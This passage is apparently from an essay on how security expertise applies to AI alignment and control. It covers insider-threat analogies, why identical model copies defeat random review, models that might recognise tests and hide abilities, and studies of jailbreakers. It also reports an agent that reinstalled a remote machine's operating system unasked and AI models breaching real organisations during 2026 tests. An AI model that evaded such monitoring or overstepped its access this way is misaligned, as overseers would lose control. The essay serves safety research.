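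Others in the debate used "security mindset" to mean the rules of careful software engineering, or the way the security profession gives credit. Yudkowsky had added to the confusion by using Schneier's term for his own idea of a deeper skill. He knew this and has one of his characters, Amber, accuse another, Coral, of stealing the term. Coral replies that worrying about donotreply.com, whether or not anyone will register it, is definitely part of what security professionals mean.

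### Does training fight back?

Pope first argues that most fields manage without the security mindset, which is why people find it so counterintuitive. He thinks training an AI is more like raising a child than like computer security, and a parent who tried to guarantee in advance that a child would have exactly the intended goals would be a terrible parent. He also thinks machine learning is so strange that intuitions from any other field will mislead people, much as everyday intuitions do about quantum physics.

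The first of these arguments is weak against Schneier's habit, since many fields might do better with more of it, but stronger against imported judgement. Pope's example is generative adversarial networks, a method for training AI to produce images. Yudkowsky had cited them as the sort of complicated idea that doesn't work on the first try, but according to their inventor, Ian Goodfellow, they worked within a day. One wrong guess doesn't discredit Yudkowsky's judgement, but it supports Pope's advice to learn how hard machine learning is from machine learning itself.

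Pope's most interesting argument is that a successful training method will keep working, because nothing in the training process is studying the method to defeat it. A filter that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers will find out what gets through. But a training method that gives an AI good values 99 times out of 100 will stay that good. Pope thought such a method would be close to a full solution, since developers could train several models and have them check one another.

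Pope accepted that users attack chatbots, but argued that the chatbots are not trying to jailbreak themselves. People can break under torture or starvation too, and nobody concludes that they have bad values. He would judge a person or AI by whether they try to avoid situations that would make them act badly.

A reader replied that in AI the system itself is intelligent, so researchers should ask of any alignment proposal what happens if the AI thinks about it. Pope agreed that a misaligned AI would "think back" and that the security mindset would then be appropriate. But he argued that the training process doesn't think back, and that the possibility of a hostile AI in the future doesn't make today's research adversarial. The reader accepted that training isn't trying to trick anyone, but argued that most choices of training data and scoring would fail to produce an aligned AI, so choosing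 them well takes the security mindset.

Pope and Yudkowsky agreed that training has no intentions but disagreed about how easy it is to get right. Yudkowsky had already conceded in 2017 that the problem was selection for strange states, not an enemy. Pope's argument about the 99% method is better, because it doesn't depend on whether anyone is hostile. It holds for a developer who trains a model once, but less well for one who finds a fault, changes the scoring and trains again, because each new round searches for whatever the new scoring fails to penalise. The developer may still end up patching one flaw after another, like elspood's client, even though the search isn't adapting on purpose.

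Rohin Shah, whose team at Google DeepMind now borrows a lot from security, took a middle position in an earlier discussion on LessWrong. He argued that the sensible plan is to avoid building a powerful adversary, and Yudkowsky's allies told him that was also their plan. Without an adversary, Shah thought, developers need very low failure rates but don't have to withstand a determined search for flaws. But because a chance failure could create an adversary that would be hard to correct, he expected any plan involving powerful AI to need some security-like thinking. On this view, alignment needs the security mindset mainly as a precaution, to check the tests that are supposed to reveal a hostile model before it becomes powerful.

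Evidence from recent models partly supports Pope. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, published on Windows on Theory in early 2026, judged that models were becoming more aligned as they became more capable, on several measures including how well they follow their developers' specifications. It also warned that the improvement wasn't enough for the higher stakes, and that adversarial robustness, the ability to withstand deliberate attempts to break a model, remained unsolved. This is roughly what we would expect from Pope's distinction between training good values and resisting attackers. But the post presents its graphs as intuitions, and measures of good behaviour can't rule out that a model behaves well because it is being measured.

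### Are neural networks too forgiving for the analogy?

Another objection is that neural networks tolerate changes that would break an ordinary program. A single wrong letter can stop a program from running. Engineers can double the size of a neural network, replace it with another or delete some of its internal numbers at random, and it will often work as well as before or better. One commenter concluded that the security mindset leads to false predictions about neural networks and shouldn't be applied to them.

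This objection confuses robustness to accidents with robustness to attacks, a distinction Coral illustrates with the example of the one-kilobyte input. Neural networks keep working after most accidents, such as having numbers deleted at random, but the tiny changes that made a model mistake Carlini's cat for guacamole were chosen to fool it. Another commenter pointed out that programs that play the board game Go better than any human can still lose to simple strategies aimed at gaps in their play. A program that handles accidents well may give its developers false confidence about attacks.

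A defender of the objection replied that few of these failures are misalignment. A Go program that loses to a trick still has the goal of winning, if it has goals at all. The objection therefore fails as an argument about attacks, but it shows why software engineering's rules about exactness may not apply to the goals a model has learned.

### One skill or two?

John Maxwell doubted that the deeper skill Yudkowsky describes is separate from ordinary paranoia. In a computer security course he had recently taken, the exam marks had a single peak. He would have expected two if people either have the talent or lack it. This is weak evidence, because an exam on known flaws and standard principles may not test the deeper skill.

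Maxwell was more persuasive about Yudkowsky's evidence. Coral repeatedly argues that the internet would be far more secure if the deeper skill were common or easy to teach. Maxwell thought most organisations lack even ordinary paranoia, because nobody rewards an employee for an attack that never happens. One company he worked for was attacked because an engineer had used the standard command for displaying text instead of the safe one, a mistake that a simple search of the code would have caught. Another reader, who had worked for a consultancy on identity theft, wondered whether companies are right to be lax when fraud is a tiny part of their costs. If incentives explain most of the insecurity, then the insecurity is weak evidence of how rare the skill is.

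He also questioned one of Coral's favourite examples. She mocks websites that require capital letters and punctuation in a password instead of measuring its entropy, or how hard it is to guess. But entropy depends on how the user chose the password, which the website can't see. A random generator could in principle produce "aaaaaaaaaa".

Maxwell also disagreed with Coral's claim that every exposed part of a secure system needs to be robust. The operating system Qubes keeps programs so strictly apart that, roughly speaking, only the layer separating them has to be correct. He took this as a sign that a problem can look hopeless until somebody frames it differently, and suggested that the same might be true of alignment. Another reader replied that the Qubes team had made security a main goal from the start, under expert leaders with plenty of authority, as Coral recommends. Both seem right.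 Qubes did reframe the problem, but the people behind it knew computer security extremely well, so it is a poor precedent for newcomers to AI.

One of Yudkowsky's defenders agreed that he had given little evidence that the deeper skill is often untrainable, but said he had meant only to raise the possibility. In the MIRI dialogue, Coral concedes that the boundary may be fuzzy, but insists that deep ideas are rarer than shallow ones and that fewer people come up with them.

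Whom an AI company should hire depends partly on who is right. If the deeper skill is a rare talent, most security professionals don't have it, and a company may hire ten of them without getting anyone who does. If it lies on a continuum with ordinary paranoia, good security people can work towards it. Maxwell said that he would rather bet on a developer with ordinary paranoia, familiar tools and security as an explicit goal than on one with the security mindset, unfamiliar tools and no such goal. Because he varied the tools and the goal together, we can't tell which he thought mattered more. But his preference is consistent with the experiments in which scientists working outside their own speciality reasoned well and still designed poor studies.

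### Failures that nobody has demonstrated

The forum writer lc, a critic of the security industry, warned in March 2023 that it often rewards people for predicting failures. An expert who correctly calls a threat unimportant gets no credit, because everyone later considers the judgment obvious. An expert who wrongly calls a threat serious is not penalized, because everyone forgets within three years. The safest course is therefore to warn about everything and claim credit when some of the warnings come true. If AI companies adopt this habit, they will have long lists of dangers and little idea which ones matter.

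However, lc's remedy also comes from security. Many hackers refuse to take a claimed flaw seriously until someone demonstrates it, ideally in a real product but at least in a toy program. lc was complaining that alignment researchers had adopted the security profession's habit of imagining flaws without its demand for proof, not arguing that the security mindset doesn't carry over.

One reply is that some failures are too dangerous to wait for. A commenter suggested that people might take AI risk seriously only after a demonstration comparable to the first atomic bomb test. Another answered that demonstrations also help researchers, who can't tell whether they are making progress without some contact with real failures.

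Pope also pointed out that in computer security it is usually clear whether somebody has broken in, whereas alignment researchers often disagree about what a result means. Some of them had suggested that training might produce "optimization demons", patterns that exploit flaws in the search and take it over for their own benefit. One forum user built a small artificial case, with 16 adjustable numbers, in which this happened. About two and a half years later, another researcher made the case slightly more realistic by raising the count to 1,000. The results were very different, and weakly suggested that demons become less likely in larger systems. Researchers disagreed about how to interpret both experiments. A critic of the security mindset complained that many more people had probably read the alarming result than the reassuring one, which is the bias lc described.

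Demonstrations have since become easier. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes research on "model organisms", in which scientists try to produce misalignment in real models within toy environments, much as biologists study fruit flies. They can measure how hard it is to produce and test which remedies work. This partly meets lc's demand, because a researcher who predicts a failure can now try to produce it. But making a model misbehave shows only that the failure is possible. Pope and Yudkowsky disagree about whether ordinary training would produce it, and that question remains open.

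## Is AI control closer to conventional security?

Pope and Yudkowsky disagree about whether ordinary training will produce a hostile model. Researchers who work on AI control don't have to settle this, because they assume that the model is hostile. Pope accepted that the security mindset would be appropriate against a misaligned AI, so his main objection to it doesn't apply to control.

In *AI Control with Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt* (2024), an interview on the AXRP podcast, the host Daniel Filan suggested that control raises questions such as whether somebody can break through a wall, while alignment requires thinking about how a neural network generalises and how it encodes desires. Shlegeris agreed. Security specialists have spent their careers on questions of the first kind, so control ought to suit them better than alignment.

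In *AI Control and Why AI Security People Should Care*, Shlegeris defended the assumption of a hostile model to security specialists by pointing to practices in their own field. Cryptographers assume that the enemy knows everything about the method except the key. He also retold a second-hand story about Robert Gates, a former US Secretary of Defense. A senator asked Gates to guarantee that his department had no more moles, and Gates said that of course he couldn't. Shlegeris concluded that a department's security shouldn't depend on having no moles, and he thinks the same applies to AI companies and hostile models.

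### The closest match

In Redwood Research's *Fields that I reference when thinking about AI takeover prevention* (August 2024), Shlegeris judged that work on insider threats was the closest match to AI control. Examples of insider threats include a bank teller who takes money from customers' accounts and a programmer who sabotages their company's code out of spite.

The developer of an AI that works inside the company is in much the same position as the bank, because it decides what the AI can reach, and wider access makes the AI both more useful and more dangerous. Insiders also have more to lose than outsiders if they are caught. A stranger blocked by a website can come back under another name, but an employee who is caught loses access and may face prosecution. A hostile AI would also be in a much worse position once its developer knew it was hostile.

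Some remedies also carry over. Shlegeris takes one from a Google book on building secure systems. Instead of letting engineers log in to a live server with the power to do anything, a company gives them a tool that performs only the repairs they usually need. Engineers rarely need more than that, so a colleague can approve each exception, or the team can review them all at a weekly meeting. A developer could restrict an AI in the same way.

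Other conventional remedies don't carry over to AI. A company that worries about corrupt employees often has a randomly chosen colleague check each person's work. If one employee in a hundred is a spy, a random reviewer will also be a spy about one time in a hundred, and two independent reviewers will both be spies about one time in 10,000. But copies of a single model aren't independent. If the copy that wrote the code is hostile, the copy that reviews it probably is too, and even a tenth reviewer would add very little protection. Shlegeris therefore considers random review useless against a hostile AI. A security specialist should see this problem quickly, because Coral's argument about the seven encryption keys has the same form.

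Shlegeris also lists differences that help the developer. Employees go home, talk to one another and complain about new procedures. A developer can watch everything an AI does, control what it sees and retrain it when the procedures change. But developers know less about their AI's possible motives and strategies than employers usually know about their staff's.

He found fewer ideas to borrow for judging whether a set of safeguards is good enough. His impression is that organisations assess their defences against insiders with checklists, common sense and a bit of red teaming. Safety engineers, who work to prevent plane crashes and chemical plant explosions, argue much more methodically that a system won't fail, but they mostly don't face an opponent. He also looked at the mock commando raids that US inspectors stage at nuclear power plants, and doubted that physical security offers a general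 method.

Shlegeris thought the field closest in method to AI control was probably adversarial risk analysis, which applies game theory to practical security decisions. Los Angeles airport, for example, apparently randomises its security patrols to minimise the risk from a terrorist who responds as effectively as possible. This works well when planners understand the opponent's options. Developers know much less about what a hostile AI could do, and Shlegeris knew of nobody who had used the method to argue that they had met a safety obligation. An AI company therefore can't simply hire someone from one of these fields to certify that its safeguards are sufficient.

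### Few parts, poorly understood

Leaving insider threats aside, Shlegeris doesn't think the computer security mindset is very close to the one that control requires. Conventional security failures come from unexpected interactions between parts that people understand individually. In SQL injection, engineers understand both the website and the database, and the vulnerability comes from how the two interact. By comparison, he writes, an AI system has "vastly fewer moving parts that you have vastly less understanding of". His example is a model that does something bad after someone adds a string of gibberish to a request. An engineer couldn't find that weakness by tracing how the components fit together, because it lies inside the model.

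One reader objected that each of a model's parameters is a part, so a model has at least as many parts as ordinary software. Shlegeris replied that thinking about parameters separately doesn't help anyone plan for the risks. In practice people reason about the model as a whole, and at that level there are few parts.

Shlegeris's criticism is narrower than it sounds, because Schneier's habit of asking how somebody could make a system fail applies however many parts the system has. Specialists who look for bad interactions will also keep finding them around the model, as with the `ping` hole in Claude Code. Shlegeris himself expects that a catastrophe would probably involve a model exploiting ordinary security holes, and he classes most of the work of limiting an AI's access as security engineering. But he doubts security specialists' instincts about the model itself. The experiments with scientists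 give the same reason for doubt, since the outsiders reasoned well but did not know which factors mattered.

He has more sympathy for the attitude of theoretical computer security, the branch that includes much of cryptography. Its researchers take a very adversarial approach, similar to the one he recommends, and he thinks the field teaches some security mindset. But they rely on mathematical proof. A cryptographer might show that anyone who could break a code could also solve a problem that mathematicians believe is too hard. AI developers have almost no mathematical guarantees about their models, so cryptographers who moved into AI control would bring a useful attitude but couldn't use many of their tools.

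### Outsiders and insiders

In a 2025 post, *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans*, Shlegeris divided security work by whether it guards against insiders or outsiders. Facebook's users are outsiders, and nothing a user types into a post must ever let them read a stranger's private messages. Facebook has a great many users, but each needs only a few abilities, so the company can enforce this with fixed rules in its software.

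Facebook's engineers are insiders who need much wider access than its users, and no simple rule can distinguish a useful code change from a malicious one. Companies therefore rely on people. A colleague reviews new code before it goes live, and several engineers approve a sensitive command. This is practical because a company has far fewer engineers than users. It can also fire engineers it catches, or have them arrested, so they can't keep probing its defences as outsiders can. Shlegeris accepts that defence against insiders and defence against outsiders lie on a spectrum, since companies also have staff who investigate odd events to catch hackers.

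An AI that does an engineer's job is hard to guard against because it needs an insider's access and its copies may outnumber the staff. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Shlegeris imagined a data centre with enough computing power to run 100,000 capable AIs in parallel.

Shlegeris reported that security staff at AI companies often fail to anticipate this. When they discuss AIs working as engineers and researchers, they seem to picture the AIs mostly as outsiders who will work through a small, carefully locked-down system. He guessed that AIs would need much wider access to do their jobs, but said he wasn't sure and that it was very important to find out.

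If he is right, the security staff's existing knowledge may be keeping them from considering other solutions, which is the danger that *Expertise as mental set* describes. But this is one person's testimony, and Shlegeris did not say how many people he had talked to or at which companies. He also runs an organisation whose work would fill the gap he describes. The situation may also have changed since then. Google DeepMind's 2026 plan for AI control compares untrusted agents to a rogue employee, so at least one company now plans for AIs as insider threats.

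Several readers answered that none of this was new to security people. One, with a background in corporate IT and systems administration, had seen them take the distinction seriously in other settings. In a large company, the administrators who run most of the systems ideally have no access to the logs of their own actions or to the system that grants permissions. The US government keeps a separate network for its secrets, with its own cables and shielded rooms. This reader supposed that staff who treat AIs as outsiders have in mind a hard boundary between the computers that run the model and the tools the model may use. The reader thought a company could probably get at least 80% of the benefit with no more than 20% of the access.

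Another reader was ruder, and told someone who had found the distinction new that they probably didn't work in IT. This reader saw AI as a tool like a script, with no intentions of its own. Someone else pointed out that the most damaging outsiders steal an insider's password, which makes insiders and outsiders harder to tell apart. They also argued that companies give employees broad permissions partly to keep them happy. Nobody would stay in a job that required asking permission for the same step a thousand times, but an AI can work that way.

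These replies show that practitioners know the distinction and already use strict boundaries. The readers were mostly describing ordinary corporate IT, so their replies don't show what security staff at AI companies expect. The remaining disagreement is about how much access companies will give their AIs, which depends on commercial pressure as much as on security.

Shlegeris had felt that pressure himself. He told the security specialists about a simple agent he had written, which at first asked him to press a key before it ran each command. He removed this step because having to approve harmless commands every few seconds made the agent worthless to him. When he later asked the agent to work out how to log in to another computer, it logged in, then reinstalled the operating system and left the machine unable to start. One reader of his 2025 post expected companies to give in to the same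 temptation, since agents that do a whole job are cheaper and easier to build. Another replied that human programmers would also work faster with unlimited access, and most companies still refuse it. Neither reader offered figures, but the second reader's point is a fair reason to think that security's old rules could survive.

### What personnel security offers

Organisations also protect themselves through personnel security, which means choosing whom to trust and then watching them. In *Control & Computer Security* (2025), Steve Kelly, a retired FBI agent who worked on cyber cases for most of his career, explains to Shlegeris how the US government does this. Before hiring, an agency checks that a candidate is competent and has no criminal record or drug problem. For a security clearance, investigators may examine the candidate's life since age 18 and talk to the neighbours.

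Once people are inside, agencies restrict them to what their work requires and watch for anything unusual, on the assumption that vetting sometimes fails. An employee may have been hostile from the start, or may have turned after a divorce or money trouble. The US government began tightening its controls after the soldier Chelsea Manning leaked classified files, and Edward Snowden leaked files from the National Security Agency during that effort. Every agency with classified information now has to run an insider threat programme.

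Shlegeris asked how the government divides its effort between vetting people and controlling them afterwards, which he compared to the choice between alignment and control. Kelly couldn't say. He also thought nobody knew whether the US government was better or worse at this than other countries. Personnel security therefore has well-developed methods but little feedback on how well they work. That makes its specialists' intuitions, even their intuitions about people, hard to trust by Kahneman and Klein's conditions.

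Paul Martin, who once headed the British government's centre for protective security, and Sarah Mercer of the Alan Turing Institute also call the evidence on both human and AI insiders flimsy in *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025). They define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and think the definition works equally well for an AI. They describe a human insider by asking whether the person means harm, whether somebody else is directing them, how well they hide, when they turned and how much access they have. They think all of these questions make sense for an AI too.

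Vetting is the part of personnel security that carries over worst. An AI has no identity papers, school records or debts to check. Martin and Mercer suggest some loose equivalents: a developer's published description of a model could serve as its CV, tests of honesty could stand in for interviews, and a body such as the UK's AI Security Institute could keep something like a criminal record for AI systems. An employer would learn less from any of these than from a neighbour who has known a human candidate for years.

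Monitoring carries over much better. Organisations already use software that flags unusual behaviour by employees or stops them from sending out confidential data, and Martin and Mercer think similar measures could work for AIs. They note that most known human insiders turned against their organisations after joining, and an AI's behaviour may also change when its developers alter its instructions or upgrade it. They propose having models from different companies check one another, in place of the colleague who notices that something is wrong. This should reduce the problem of identical copies, though models trained on similar data may still share faults.

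Martin and Mercer are less convincing about how common AI insiders already are. One of their cases is a news story about a small robot that persuaded twelve others to leave a showroom, and the rest are laboratory experiments. As they point out, these experiments don't show that a model intended to deceive anyone the way a person would.

A small exercise, involving only one comparison, gives more direct evidence that insider-threat work can improve plans for AI. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) compares a safety case for a company it calls RobotCorp with guidance on human insiders from the National Protective Security Authority, the successor to the centre Martin once headed. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough. Both documents treated sabotage as important, but the safety case ignored the possibility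 that an AI might influence a malicious employee, help one become more skilled, or let an outsider into the company's systems. The researchers accepted that these omissions might be reasonable in a research exercise, but thought that in real safety work they could point to a failure in choosing which risks to examine.

US rules on insider risk don't clearly apply to AI. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) found that most government policies define an insider as a person or as personnel. They recommend adapting the established measures by testing models under hostile conditions, monitoring them continuously and adding controls that hold even if the tests and monitoring fail. They also call the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by human staff. This goes too far, because having one copy of a model check another's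 work doesn't help in the way that a second employee does.

According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), even leading AI developers have acknowledged that they can't yet defend themselves against sophisticated human insiders, such as employees who work with a foreign intelligence service. A company that applies its insider-threat programme to AI may therefore start with one that doesn't yet stop the most capable people.

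### Testing people and testing models

The table's comparison of the three kinds of opponent is partly a matter of judgement. The figure of 100,000 copies comes from a hypothetical case described by Shlegeris.

| | Outside attacker | Human insider | AI working inside a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | What the company offers the public, unless a break-in succeeds | What the job requires, and often more as time passes | What the developer grants, which may be wide if the AI does an engineer's work |
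| Number | Potentially very many | Usually a few among many honest employees | Perhaps 100,000 copies, most of which may be hostile if one is |
| What is known of their motives | Often familiar, such as theft or spying, but the attacker may be anonymous | Familiar, such as money, grievance or ideology, and vetting may turn up warning signs | Little; the AI may have no harmful motive, or one that nobody expected |
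| Can the company test them freely? | No, but it can test its own defences | Only within legal and ethical limits | Yes, very many times, though the AI may recognise a test |

Kelly explained why testing people is hard. The US airport security agency sometimes tries to get weapons past its own staff, which is easy to arrange because the inspectors are looking for something specific. A sting operation, in which investigators tempt somebody to commit a crime, risks entrapment, which means inducing people to do what they weren't otherwise inclined to do. Kelly thought trying this on a randomly chosen employee would be highly unusual, and that investigators would need reasonable suspicion first. Employees, unlike AI models, have constitutional rights, he said. Fake phishing emails are an accepted exception. He had fallen for one himself, and had never heard of anyone being sacked for it.

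The other obstacle to testing employees is the time it takes. Shlegeris remarked that an employee who spent half of every day fending off fake phishing emails would get little work done. A developer can test a model once and rely on the results for every copy, so it could run tests that would take a person thousands of years. Redwood Research's *What's worse, spies or schemers?* adds that the developer can erase a model's memory after each test and then try many variations.

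The similarity between copies of a model makes random reviewers useless, but it helps a company detect hostility. Other spies may stay hidden after a company catches one, but if it catches a model being hostile even once, it learns something about every copy. However, a model may have abilities beyond any human's and conceal them during tests, whereas employers have a fair idea of what a human spy can do.

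*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) is much more pessimistic about testing. It argues that no test before release can detect an AI insider, because such an AI by definition behaves well in tests and misbehaves only in use. The conclusion follows from that definition, but a real model might slip in one test out of thousands. Still, the survey is right that a company can't rely on a clean test result, and its advice to monitor agents while they work agrees with Kelly's assumption that some insiders will get through.

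Security experience is least helpful when a company has caught a hostile AI. Agencies usually take access away from an employee they suspect. As Shlegeris understood it, the FBI moved Robert Hanssen, who was spying for Russia, to a job without sensitive information before arresting him. A company that catches one copy of its model has to suspect every copy, and it can't easily stop using them all at once. Shlegeris wondered whether this was like discovering that an entire department was compromised. Kelly said he couldn't say, but that it would be a horrible situation. He had also mentioned organisations' plans for hurricanes and ransomware, malicious software that locks up a company's computers until it pays. Those plans may be a better guide here than spy-catching, because they are already designed for a large part of the organisation suddenly ceasing to work.

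## What happens when security people work on AI safety?

Security people have worked on AI for long enough that there is some direct evidence of how well their skills carry over. Most of that evidence shows who wants to hire them or what they worry about, and very little of it measures how good they are at the work.

### Hiring

The most confident claim comes from *AI security*, a career guide by the non-profit 80,000 Hours. According to the guide, a security specialist can learn about AI much more easily than an AI specialist can become good at security. The security specialist mostly needs concepts, which people can teach themselves, and most jobs require little or no knowledge of AI at the start. Overall, the guide says, the work "still resembles conventional infosec" (information security). Schneier said something similar about VPNs, but an AI model is much further from ordinary security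 work than a VPN is.

Many of the jobs in the 80,000 Hours guide are close to ordinary security work, though. One is protecting a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies them has the model. Another is checking whether countries are keeping to an agreement on AI, which requires cryptography and tamper-resistant hardware. 80,000 Hours thinks the shortage of people is worst in infrastructure security, hardware and verification, and among those with deep security experience who also really understand machine learning. If security people could learn AI as easily as the guide claims, people with both skills should not stay rare, and they may be rare now only because few have tried.

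In 80,000 Hours' interview collection *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025), Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, calls security a relatively mature field that people can learn elsewhere and then apply to AI. He said he was no expert, and he was talking about stopping governments from stealing model weights, which is close to protecting any other valuable file. The host mentions that 91 of the 825 vacancies on 80,000 Hours' job board were related to information security. This shows that employers want security people, but not that the people they hire do well.

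The guide makes a stronger claim about AI control, saying that cybersecurity professionals have "exactly the right skills" for it. Shlegeris, who has been trying to recruit them, is more doubtful because he found that security staff at AI companies often thought of AI workers as outsiders. 80,000 Hours wants its readers to change careers, and it gives no figures on how earlier recruits have done.

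The guide's more modest claims are easier to believe. It says that most leaders in AI safety know a lot about AI but have little hands-on security experience, and that some don't realise when an idea of theirs already exists in cybersecurity. A security specialist can save them from reinventing it just by remembering it, without any special way of thinking. The guide also warns recruits that their colleagues may know little about security, so they will get little feedback. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, that makes it hard for recruits to learn that their old intuitions no longer work.

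### Who is good at breaking language models?

When ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, people began posting ways to make it break its rules, which they called jailbreaks. Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who did this for *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), starting with those most active online. The interviewees included a penetration tester, a machine learning engineer, a game designer, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm.

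According to Inie and colleagues, attacking language models was the first kind of computer hacking that people could do in ordinary language, without special knowledge of computing. The interviewees relied on intuition and experience with the models, and one described making "snap judgments about what techniques will work". Their techniques went out of date quickly because developers kept updating the models.

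One member of a professional red team started with a methodical framework from academic research, designed for systems that output a number. When the team moved on to systems that produce text, it "went back to square one" and did what people on Twitter were doing. The team kept its aim but had to collect new tools, so even a method from adversarial machine learning, a much closer field than network security, didn't carry over well.

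The habit of looking for failures was common among people with no security career, which fits YWo's comment on Schneier's essay that people in many jobs have it. Most interviewees attacked models in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun, as Schneier says good security people do with shops and ballots. One wanted the public to understand that such systems break down at once "when faced with a clever opponent". When asked to describe what they did, the interviewees most often compared the model to a fortress, with walls to get around and guards to get past.

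However, the interviews can't show whether the penetration tester was better at it than the artist. People who tried and gave up would not have been among the most active online, so the study is weak evidence of how many people could do it. Inie and colleagues also describe an experiment by Yu and others with 92 participants. Some participants without computing training or expertise in language models could jailbreak them effectively, but participants who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking higher tended to succeed more often. This suggests that knowledge of the particular target helps, though self-ratings are a rough measure of that knowledge.

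More recent interviews suggest that language-model researchers now do much of the published work. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports interviews with 22 people who test language models, all with a background in computer science. Fourteen described themselves as experts on language models or language processing, and seven said they focused on safety or security. Fifteen were PhD students. Only three of the 16 people invited from industry agreed to take part, so the interviews largely miss company red teams, which may employ more security professionals.

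### Two kinds of red team

The term "red teaming" covers different jobs, which makes some of their differences easy to miss. *Organization Matters* (2025) counts finding cyber vulnerabilities, auditing for discrimination and detecting harmful content all as red teaming of generative AI. A security specialist has practised the first but may be no better than anyone else at the other two.

Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, compared published work on cyber and AI red teaming, using an earlier review of 69 cyber papers and 99 AI papers. None of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component. All of the AI papers did, but none reported scanning the surrounding software, analysing its vulnerabilities or agreeing terms with the client beforehand. Each community seems to test only what falls within its own specialty, much like the software experts and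 mechanical engineers whom Johnston and Warner watched assess security devices.

Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red teaming should become a branch of cyber red teaming. They think AI testers could learn to model specific attackers, agree on rules of engagement and report flaws properly. Some researchers have put great effort into getting forbidden information out of a chatbot without asking whether an attacker could find it with a web search. Others told OpenAI about a flaw that leaked training data, and OpenAI patched it, but Google later released models with the same flaw. The reporting procedures used in computer security might have prevented this.

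They also list what security people would have to learn. A model may fail only in rare situations that nobody knows how to look for, and reading its code won't explain why. Many of its weaknesses have no known fix, while a small change to the code often fixes an ordinary vulnerability. But security people have dealt with unfixable flaws before. Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors, has no general remedy, and the protocol that directs traffic between the internet's networks is insecure but too entrenched to replace. In both cases the industry blocks the attacks it knows about and adds layers of defence to make new ones harder. A specialist who has worked on such problems is probably better prepared for prompt injection than one who has only fixed vulnerabilities in web forms.

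Opponents reply that AI is fundamentally different from software, and that security's structure could hold back a fast-changing field. Sinha and colleagues answer that attackers will use whichever weakness is easier to exploit, whether it is in the AI or the software. That argument is good when the danger is a human attacker, but weaker when it is the model itself. Sinha and colleagues admit that this second case differs substantially from security's usual threat models, although they see parallels with insider threats.

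Sinha and colleagues also argue that cyber red teams can adapt to AI because they have already adapted to the internet, cloud computing and connected household devices. But people designed all of those systems part by part. A count of papers shows only that the two communities publish different things, and nobody has yet measured whether a combined team finds more.

Some teams already combine security and AI safety work. Microsoft's red team has tested more than 100 AI products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes the team's aim as imitating real attacks on the whole product, whereas safety benchmarks test only the model. The team acknowledges healthy scepticism about whether AI red teaming works.

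*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) also finds a "critical disconnect" between cybersecurity practice and AI red teaming, but recommends involving more non-technical people. It describes red teaming partly as a thought process that managers, lawyers and risk officers can use to anticipate problems. If that is right, an AI company could get some of the benefit by training its existing staff.

### Machine-learning engineers and attackers

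Engineers who build machine-learning systems show what happens without the habit of looking for security problems. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers for *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*. The interviewers asked about current projects without mentioning security, to see whether anyone would bring it up. Few studies have come this close to testing whether people notice security problems unprompted.

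Almost none of the 21 had tested a model against an attacker before releasing it, or had thought of doing so. None reported monitoring a model for attacks. They understood well how to evaluate and monitor ordinary software but didn't extend this to their models. Several believed that machine learning and security were completely separate fields. They resemble the students who remembered the fortress story but didn't use it to solve the tumour problem.

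But Mink and colleagues mostly blame the companies. Employers almost never required staff to learn about attacks on machine learning, and often nobody was clearly responsible for defending the model. The machine-learning and security teams worked separately and rarely talked to each other. This supports Maxwell's view that incentives explain much of the insecurity that Yudkowsky attributed to people lacking a rare talent. The 21 were freelancers on the website Upwork who did work such as sales forecasting, so they may tell us little about staff at a leading AI developer in 2026.

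Security analysts, whose job is to distrust software, seem to have trusted machine-learning platforms much as Tahaei and colleagues' students trusted other people's code. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) studied 28 organisations and found that many security analysts assumed the algorithms in popular platforms were already secure against manipulation. One respondent said that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic", and only six of the organisations were ready to assign staff to the problem.

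The 15 practitioners interviewed for *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) mostly accepted that ordinary security threats were real, but were less sure about attacks on models. One could not see what anyone would gain from such an attack. All 13 who mentioned a defence mentioned a conventional one, such as passwords or encryption, but only eight mentioned one that protected the model. These studies predate ChatGPT. Jailbreaks have often been in the news since then, so fewer analysts would probably make the same assumption now.

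Knowledge of the specific problem seems to matter. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* and found that earlier knowledge of machine-learning security influenced how people saw the threats. A general security background may matter too, though the evidence comes from a small survey. For *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) asked 12 professionals about their backgrounds and their concern about attacks on machine learning. Concern was associated with a background in security, but not significantly with one in machine learning.

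This is weaker than it sounds. Researchers conventionally call a link significant if chance alone would produce one as strong less than 5% of the time. The figures for the two questions about security background were 1.7% and 3.5%, and those for machine learning were 5.6% and 10.1%. With 12 people, 3.5% and 5.6% are hardly different. Nine of the 12 had worked in security and ten in machine learning, so at least seven had done both, which makes the effects hard to separate. Someone can also be very concerned about attacks without being good at finding or stopping them.

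### Tests that reached the outside world

In 2026, several AI models broke out of tests meant to contain them. The best-known case is the July break-in at Hugging Face. At the end of that month, according to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. Irregular, a security firm that 80,000 Hours lists among the most established employers in AI security, ran some of the 2026 tests in which models reached outside companies.

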